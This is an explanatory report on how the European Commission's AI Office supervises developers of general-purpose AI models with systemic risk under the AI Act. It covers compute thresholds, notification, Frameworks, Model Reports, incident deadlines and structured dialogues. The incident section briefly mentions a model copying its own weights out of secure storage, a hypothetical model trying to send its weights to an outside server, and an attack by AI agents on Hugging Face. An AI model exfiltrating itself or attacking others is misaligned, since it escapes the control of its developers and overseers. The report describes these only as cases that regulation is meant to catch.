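# How the EU engages AI developers over the risks of particular models under the AI Act

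## Which AI models does the EU supervise directly, and who does it?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers the large, adaptable models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI develop, and that they and others build into products.

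*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a "hybrid enforcement model" in which the member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, share the work. But the Commission alone supervises the developers of the models in Chapter V, through its AI Office.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities needed for "high-risk" AI systems were delayed. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change the substance of the definition of a general-purpose model, the test for systemic risk or the developers' duties.

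### Models and their providers

The Act treats models and systems separately because a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct kinds of task, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however a company releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

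This definition sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission supplied one in guidelines of July 2025. According to its summary, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication, and the total used in training is the usual measure of "compute". The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission has said they will guide its enforcement.

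The Act calls the responsible company the "provider". Under Article 3(3), this is whoever builds a model, or commissions someone else to build it, and then places it on the market under its own name or brand, even if users pay nothing. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity (Articles 3(9) and 3(10)). Most kinds of release count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines lists downloads, cloud services, integration into applications, and APIs, which let other companies' software call a model. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company that offers its model only inside its own chatbot has generally placed the model on the market too.

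Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU, such as those in California. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Chapter V sets extra duties for a small number of models that present "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) ties to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model and their customers. The Commission lists loss of control over a model as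 one example.

High-impact capabilities are those that equal or surpass what the most advanced models have shown (Article 3(64)). The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and applying it takes careful testing. Article 51(2) provides a simpler test by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page that follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, confirms that the Omnibus did not change this figure.

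An outsider can estimate roughly where a model stands. A common rule of thumb for the language models now in use is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, on which it trains. The six comes from counting about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

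6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the threshold, which the same model would have passed after about 4.2 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would use 6.3 × 10^23 floating-point operations. It would count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines but would be well below the threshold for the presumption. These estimates are rough, and a figure for the main training run alone may be too low because Article 51(2) refers to cumulative compute.

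Compute measures the effort that went into a model, and effort tracks ability only loosely. The Act allows for error in both directions:

- A provider above the line may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them (Article 52(2) and (3)).
- The Commission may designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific advisers, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. In a set of answers to common questions, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive here. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

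The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because better algorithms get more out of the same compute (Article 51(3)). It had not changed the threshold as of the July 2026 consolidation.

### What the providers must do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model presents systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

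Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights and certain other information. The exemption does not apply to models that present systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid the heavier rules by releasing a very capable model as open source.

### Who does what

The AI Office has no legal existence separate from the Commission. Article 3(47) defines it as a function of the Commission, and references to the AI Office in the Act are to be read as references to the Commission. In practice, the office's staff receive the documents and talk to the companies, while the Commission makes formal decisions, such as imposing fines.

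Two bodies advise it. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, has one representative from each member state. It advises on how to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, among other things, and the AI Office attends its meetings without a vote (Articles 65 and 66). The Commission selects the experts on the scientific panel, who must be independent of any AI provider. They help develop ways to test models, advise on which models present systemic risk, and can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that worries them (Article 68). A separate advisory forum for industry, civil society and academia has a more general role.

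National authorities mostly deal with AI systems. They cannot enforce Chapter V, because Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" it (text from activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A national market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to act when it needs help with its own tasks. For example, a regulator examining a recruitment tool might need information about the model inside it that only the model's developer can provide.

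Without central supervision, 27 national authorities would be examining the same model, because a developer that opens an API in the EU reaches all 27 countries at once. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central supervision also avoids the fragmentation that slowed enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. National authorities enforce that law, and critics have accused some of them of inconsistency and of having too few resources. But Christoph also points out that the AI Office unit in charge of systemic-risk models is small, and that no national authority can step in if it falls behind. The Omnibus as first proposed would add to the AI Office's work by making it the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

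### The year of duties without enforcement

Three dates matter, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets them out:

- From 2 August 2025, the duties apply to providers, starting with models that they place on the market after that date.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must bring models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

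The first two dates differ because the duties are in Chapter V, which began to apply in August 2025, while the Commission's powers over providers are in Section 5 of Chapter IX, which began to apply a year later. A provider that ignored its duties in January 2026, for example, was breaking the law, but the Commission had no power under the Act to demand its documents, test its model or fine it.

In the year before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission "expected" providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff and offered them help with compliance in return. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which the office received information and pressed providers to improve how they assess and mitigate risk. These talks have continued since the powers took effect.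 The Commission still regards them as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its powers for cases where talks are not enough. In those cases, it can request information and access to a model, order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The 2027 date also leaves a gap. A model released in June 2025 stays outside the rules until August 2027, even if it exceeds the compute threshold and is still widely used. A new model that the same company released three months later gets no such delay. The gap matters less as developers replace their older models.

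### The Code of Practice

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are brief and general. Article 55, for example, requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process open to companies, academics and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few whose models present systemic risk.

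The Code is voluntary. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act allow providers to "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is available, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Following the Code does not make a signatory immune from enforcement. The law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) says that adherence should bring a "presumption of compliance", but the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

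The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The page had listed 28 in April. It has since dropped eight names, none of them major model developers, and added one. Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

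Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, that it would not sign. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. Meta has since agreed to sign a different code under the Act (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). That code covers the labelling of AI-generated content and does not address systemic risk.

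Signing the Code mostly changes how the Commission checks a company. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, including the reports on individual models that the safety chapter requires, according to its *General FAQ* on signing the Code. A provider that hasn't signed has the same duties under the Act but has to explain how its own measures satisfy them, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office knows less about what the provider is doing. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then be in Meta's position, still bound by every duty in the Act.

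## What must a developer tell the AI Office about a model without being asked?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must contact the AI Office without being asked in two cases: when it learns that a model will cross the compute threshold, and when a serious incident occurs. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also send a Framework, which describes how they manage systemic risk in general, and a Model Report on each model. Providers submit all of these through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission uses to keep the documents confidential and authentic. They send the technical documentation that Article 53 requires only if the AI Office asks for it.

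### Notification

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

A company usually knows well before training ends whether its model will cross the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory recitals, explains that training takes a lot of planning and that companies allocate the computing power in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should therefore estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week notification period, possibly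 months before anyone can test the model. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep checking for as long as the model exists, because further training can raise the total above it.

The notification is short. The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it arrived at the figure. It need not describe what the model can do unless it wants to contest the classification. The provider should count compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, even data it later discarded, but may leave out compute used for testing. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%, so a provider could in good faith estimate 8 × 10^24 for a model that in fact takes 1.04 × 10^25, and it would not notify until it found the difference through its own monitoring.

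### Contesting the classification

A provider that believes its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk must argue this in the notification, and it bears the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way. The Commission also strongly advises it to include details such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model will use. To succeed, the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

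The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will look at how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and at anything else that affects its capabilities. The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, so a provider whose model only just exceeds the threshold should have a better chance as the leading models improve. A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The guidelines rule out the most obvious such argument, that the provider's safeguards make the model safe. A model with safeguards is still classified as having systemic risk, though the safeguards help the provider meet its duty to reduce that risk.

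If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and it may then reverse its decision.

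Many more companies may soon want to use this procedure. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow that chapter. When the Code came out, they urged the Commission to set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and to consider raising the threshold.

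### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate models itself. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the condition, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out and may fine the provider for the omission. The provider's duties then count from the day the model met the condition. The Commission may also designate a model that falls outside the condition but matches the most advanced models in capabilities or impact. In that case, the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of the designation.

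The European Commission also lists capability test results, the number of users and scalability as examples of criteria for this second kind of decision. Such a decision could be useful for models trained by "distillation", which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the guidelines, the compute used for the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, so a distilled model can be very capable yet stay below the threshold.

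The Commission has been able to make these decisions since 2 August 2025, a year before it gained its other powers over providers. Article 52(6) requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### The Framework

A notification alerts the AI Office that a model is coming. The office needs the company's Framework to learn how the company will decide whether the model is safe enough to release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, specifies what goes into the Framework.

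For each systemic risk, the company normally defines "tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. The company also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The rest of the Framework covers the lighter tests that the company runs at set points in development, the people responsible for managing risk, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to release a model. Every signatory must consider four risks:

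- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company sets its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. It has to justify its choices and leave a safety margin, but the Code sets no common limit, so two signatories could look at the same test result and reach different decisions. The AI Office tries to narrow this freedom. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the office took the position that companies may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. Such clauses generally let a company judge its model by how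 much risk it adds beyond that of models already available, which can justify weaker safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model.

The company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it releases the model. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. After release, the company reviews the Framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works or that the company isn't following it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, offers a free template for writing a Framework to the Code's specifications (METR, 2025).

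### How to read a single measure

Many of the Code's measures use words such as "appropriate" and "clearly", and companies have to work out what these mean in practice. Commitment 8, on who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, is a good example. Its Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities, which the company must allocate and then describe in its Framework:

- overseeing how the company manages risk
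- "owning" the risks, which means managing them day to day
- supporting and monitoring the people who do so
- giving the board assurance that the arrangements work.

The Code lets the company allocate responsibility for risk to suit its structure, but describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient. In it, a board committee oversees risk, the executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing it, and an executive who does not run those activities monitors it. A head of internal audit or someone similar reports to the board on whether the arrangement is adequate.

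The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, tries to establish how companies should read the commitment and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The study applies the three usual methods of legal interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and "effet utile", the EU law principle that a rule should have practical effect. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set priorities and draw up a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

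The rule on the executive who monitors risk shows how these methods can lead to different answers. The Code says that this person "must not also be responsible" for activities such as research and product development. Under the ordinary meaning of those words, the company could still tie the executive's bonus to how quickly it releases new models. That would work against the purpose of the rule, which is to have someone independent check the people who build the models. The surrounding text also weighs against such a bonus, since Measure 8.3 mentions incentives and "sufficient independence" for risk staff as signs of a healthy risk culture. Proportionality matters more for small companies, and the Code's version of the rule for them requires one executive to monitor risk but doesn't repeat the ban on other responsibilities.

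The Code's recitals favour reading it according to its purpose, because AI develops too quickly for the drafters to foresee every case. A company that relies on a narrow reading of one sentence therefore takes a risk. The study's checklist is advice, but it gives signatories a reasonable idea of what the AI Office may look for.

### The Model Report

The Model Report is the most detailed document that the AI Office receives about a model without asking. It includes:

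- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how the company expects people to use it
- the principles the model should follow, and its system prompt, which is the set of instructions it receives before a user writes anything
- the company's reasons for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant tests and an account of how the company ran them
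- the safeguards, their limitations, and the measures against theft of the model
- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

With each relevant test, the company sends at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help the AI Office interpret the scores. For example, a low score on a hacking test could mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused to try, or that the test software failed. But five samples will rarely reveal uncommon behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including an example. The company must add any other examples important for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more random ones.

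The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risks. In that case, the public could have the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results. The Code does not require the company to wait for the office's approval in either case. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it, an exception that could matter for American developers.

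Afterwards, the company must update the report whenever it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. This might happen because the model gains new tools, people start using it differently, or a similar model causes a serious incident. If the company's own change to the model triggers an update, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing that change. It must complete other updates within "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, the company also sends an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed.

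The updates also matter because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. The AI Office may therefore learn of a much improved version through an update to an existing report, with no new notification.

### Outside evaluators

Most of a Model Report is the company's own account. The main exception is the work of independent external evaluators, whom signatories must bring in to test the model for systemic risks before release. These evaluators may not depend on the company financially or in any other way, and they need expertise in the risk concerned. The company must give them enough time, for which the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, and enough access, including to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The Model Report includes any reports the evaluators write, as far as confidentiality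 agreements allow.

A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searches early but finds no one qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could apply fairly often, since the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the market for external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent.

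After release, the company must still give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office could therefore learn of a problem from a published paper before the problem appears in an updated Model Report.

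### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
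| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Weekends presumably count towards these deadlines, because the Code refers to "days" here and to "business days" elsewhere. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, the model's part in it and the company's response, as far as the company knows. The root cause analysis can come later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code's recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

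It is less clear which incidents count. The Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, and the European Commission applies that definition to models by analogy. The definition covers the harms in the table except cybersecurity breaches. The Commission adds serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. A company could challenge this interpretation in court. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

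A developer does not have to file a separate incident report for a near miss. If a model tries to copy its weights to an outside server and a firewall stops it, for example, the Code's deadlines for incident reports do not apply. The developer may still have to update its Model Report, and the AI Office would then learn of the attempt, but possibly weeks or months later.

### Companies that have not signed

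A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must still notify the AI Office of its models and report serious incidents, but it does not have to produce a Framework or a Model Report. Instead, it sends the AI Office a report on its own measures, and the European Commission assesses whether those measures are adequate.

This gives the company more freedom over what it sends and when. The guidelines don't list what its report should contain, and they have no equivalent of the six-monthly update. The company also has no fixed number of days to report an incident, so it and the Commission may disagree about whether a report sent after two weeks came "without undue delay". But signatories that break the rules may receive a lower fine, because the Commission can treat what they have done under the Code as a mitigating factor.

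In the first year, the AI Office also assumed that signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments were acting in good faith, and did not regard them as having broken the Code. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

### An example from start to finish

Suppose a fictional company, Tern, has signed the Code and is planning its first model above the threshold, which it intends to release in the EU. Tern takes all the time the rules allow.

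| Date | What happens | What the AI Office knows | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Tern approves a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations | Nothing | – |
| 25 January | Tern notifies the Commission | A large model is coming | Tern's estimate |
| 22 February | Tern approves its Framework | Nothing new | – |
| 1 March | Tern sends the Framework | How Tern plans to judge and reduce risks | Tern's own criteria and reasoning |
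| 5 to 30 July | Outside evaluators test the model | Nothing new, unless Tern volunteers it | – |
| 7 September | Tern releases the model and sends an interim report | Why Tern considers the risks acceptable | Tern, although the office's staff can now try the model themselves |
| 28 September | Tern sends the full Model Report | Test results, samples, safeguards and security | Tern, plus any reports by the outside evaluators |
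| 10 November | Tern discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights | Nothing, unless the news gets out | – |
| 15 November | Tern sends its first incident report | What Tern has established so far, and its response | Tern's investigation |
| 13 December | Tern sends an update | Progress since the first report | Tern's investigation |
| 20 December | Tern completes its corrective measures | Nothing new | – |
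| 18 February 2028 | Tern sends its final report | The cause of the breach | Tern's investigation |

The longest gap is between 1 March and 7 September. In those six months, Tern finishes training the model, tests what it can do and decides to release it, but the Code does not require Tern to send the AI Office any of the test results. The European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, which could fill the gap if Tern agrees. Otherwise, the office has only Tern's compute estimate and its Framework, neither of which contains test results for the new model.

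After the release, the office has more evidence to check Tern's account against. Its staff can use the model, researchers can publish their findings, and companies that build on the model can complain to the office if they think Tern has broken the rules. Claims about how the model behaves are much easier to check than claims about what happens inside Tern, such as how well it protects the weights.

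In the breach, for example, outsiders may have no way of knowing that someone has copied the weights, and the five days start only when Tern becomes aware of it. If the intruder had got in on 1 October and Tern had noticed nothing until 10 November, the report would still be on time. A slow discovery might suggest that Tern's security was inadequate, but the AI Office would depend on Tern's investigation to learn when the intrusion began.

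Tern must also reconsider its Model Report. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards, so any argument that relied on Tern monitoring its users no longer holds for the stolen copy. The Code requires Tern to complete the updated report within a reasonable time, without setting a date, and to send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

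## How does a dialogue about a particular model begin, and when does it become formal?

An incident report like Tern's will usually leave the AI Office with questions. The office can ask them informally, in a phone call or a meeting, or it can invite the company to a "structured dialogue" under the AI Act. Both may involve the same people discussing the same model, but informal contact rests on no specific power, and either side may end it. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before the Commission uses one of its powers, and the invitation alone can give the Commission more time to impose a fine.

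The articles that provide for structured dialogues took effect in August 2026, so all earlier talks were informal, including those with Anthropic about its Claude Mythos model. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models, while OpenAI had offered access unprompted.

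### Informal contact

Either side can start informal contact, which needs no particular form. For instance, the AI Office might call after reading a notification or a news story, or a company might call to ask how the office interprets a rule. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines describe its approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". The AI Office encourages companies to cooperate with it while they are training a model, especially one with systemic risk. It then expects them to report proactively and, if the Commission later considers using its powers, to engage actively, for example in a structured dialogue.

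The stated aims of cooperation during training are to make compliance easier and to get the model onto the market on time. Both depend on the office hearing about problems early. Suppose Tern describes its planned hacking test to the office in April, and its staff think the test is too easy to reveal a dangerous model. Tern can then choose a harder test before its outside evaluators start work in July. If the office's staff first read about the test in the Model Report at the end of September, Tern has already released the model and may have to test it again while people are using it.

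The AI Office may see early test results this way, but neither side gains certainty. A company can decline a meeting or leave questions unanswered without breaking any rule. The office's staff cannot clear a model for release, because the Act has no approval procedure for general-purpose models. Even if they tell Tern that its test looks adequate, the Commission could later decide that Tern failed to assess the risk properly. Tern could cite the advice in its defence, and it might reduce a fine, but it would not decide the case.

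Companies also have to consider how the Commission might use what they tell it. In the guidelines, the Commission promises to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains through supervision, but not to ignore what it has learned when it decides whether to investigate. A company that admits to a weakness in an informal meeting therefore gives the Commission a reason to send a formal request about it.

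The Act offers companies little in return for being open. When the Commission sets a fine, *Article 101* requires it to consider any commitments the company made under the Code or in a structured dialogue. The article doesn't mention informal cooperation, though the Commission could perhaps still give credit for it, since fines must be proportionate.

It is less clear whether a company can be fined for saying something false in an informal meeting. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request for information and for having "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Taken alone, those words could cover an informal answer. The surrounding text suggests a narrower reading, since a formal request must warn the company about fines for misleading information, and no such warning is required for an informal meeting.

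### The first year

Signatories of the Code had the most to gain from informal contact in the year before August 2026, when the AI Office assumed they were acting in good faith. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission said that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission was more cautious on its page for companies considering signing, where it said the office would "not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments, and gave the Code's cybersecurity measures as an example of something that takes time.

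This difference could matter if the Commission ever tried to fine a signatory for its conduct in that year. EU courts protect "legitimate expectations" only where an authority has given precise and unconditional assurances, and "not necessarily" falls short of that. Even the stronger version left the duties themselves in force. Under the guidelines, for example, companies that were already training or planning a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025, and meant to release it after that date, had to notify the Commission by 16 August.

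The guidelines also asked companies that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. A company that had never released a model with systemic risk could expect particular consideration, so that it could bring its first one to market on time.

For models released before 2 August 2025, the offer of help continues until the August 2027 deadline. If providers of these models no longer have the necessary information about the training data, for example, they don't have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data, but they must disclose and justify such gaps.

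Few outsiders can say how the first year went in practice. Andreas Mätzler is the founder of Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026), he calls the supervision in that period "very cooperative". He saw it first-hand, but only from his clients' side, and he has some reason to be polite because he has to keep working with the AI Office. He also thinks the office expected companies to use the time to prepare, for example by checking whether their models present systemic risk and by drafting their documentation.

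### Three occasions for a structured dialogue

A structured dialogue can take place before the Commission requests information, access to a model for an evaluation, or measures. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the AI Office "may initiate a structured dialogue" before the Commission sends a request for information, but the article gives no purpose for the dialogue. *Article 92* gives the purpose of a dialogue before an access request as "to gather more information on the internal testing of the model" and on the provider's safeguards. *Article 93* gives no purpose for a dialogue before measures, but it lets the provider offer commitments.

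| | Before a request for information | Before access for an evaluation | Before measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 91(2) | Article 92(7) | Article 93(2) |
| Stated purpose | None | To learn about internal testing, safeguards and other steps against systemic risk | None |
| What the Commission may do next | Request documents or other information | Request access to the model, for instance through an API or to its source code | Request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model |
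| Can it end in binding commitments? | No | No | Yes, if the model presents systemic risk |

The theft of Tern's model weights could lead to a dialogue on any of these occasions. Before requesting information, the AI Office might ask which security logs Tern keeps, so that it can request the right ones and Tern doesn't have to search for documents the office doesn't need. Before evaluating the model, it might ask how Tern has tested whether someone with the weights could remove the safeguards, and use the answer to decide which tests to run itself. Before requesting measures, it would discuss with Tern what the company should change.

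The dialogues need not happen in this order. When the AI Office checks whether a provider complies with the Act, it may evaluate a model only if the information from requests under Article 91 is insufficient, so a request will normally come first. This condition does not apply when the office investigates a systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The office could then begin with a dialogue about testing, without first requesting information.

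The AI Office could also skip the dialogue. Under all three articles it "may" start one, and none gives the provider a right to one. According to Mätzler, the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. This left little time for structured dialogues beforehand. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had since put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No structured dialogue with either company seems to have become public by then.

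### What the rules leave open

The Act sets no agenda or maximum length for a structured dialogue and does not require a record of it. It does not specify who should attend, what the AI Office must tell the company in advance or whether the public should know about the dialogue while it is taking place.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines, doesn't fill these gaps. It is detailed enough to set a 50-page limit and a minimum type size of 12 points for a company's response to the Commission's preliminary findings, but it mentions structured dialogues only once, in a list of actions that restart the time limit for fines.

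This leaves the AI Office free to fit the dialogue to the case, from one video call about a missing document to several months of meetings about a dangerous capability. But the company has no right to see the Commission's file until the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, so it may enter the dialogue without knowing what evidence the office already has. Without agreed minutes, the two sides may later disagree about what the company said or offered. A careful company would ask for a written invitation that names the article and the subject, and would send its own summary after each meeting.

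The company can also decline the invitation. Refusing a structured dialogue is not among the grounds for a fine listed in Article 101. But the AI Office has presumably sent the invitation because the Commission is considering a request, and a refusal gives the Commission little reason to delay that request. A company that refuses a dialogue about measures also loses the chance to offer commitments.

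A request for information puts much more pressure on the company than an invitation to a dialogue. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. None of these requirements applies to an invitation. The company can be fined just for ignoring a request, but not for declining an invitation.

Even a request does not mean that the Commission has opened proceedings, the formal procedure that may end in a fine. The guidelines are slightly unclear on this, because they give structured dialogues as an example of engagement at "the later stages of potential formal proceedings". The implementing regulation is newer and, unlike the guidelines, legally binding. It lists an invitation and "the opening of a proceeding" as separate actions, and it allows the Commission to use its powers over providers before it opens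 proceedings. An invitation from the AI Office to a structured dialogue therefore does not show that a company is facing proceedings.

### Binding commitments

During a dialogue about measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk at EU level. Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

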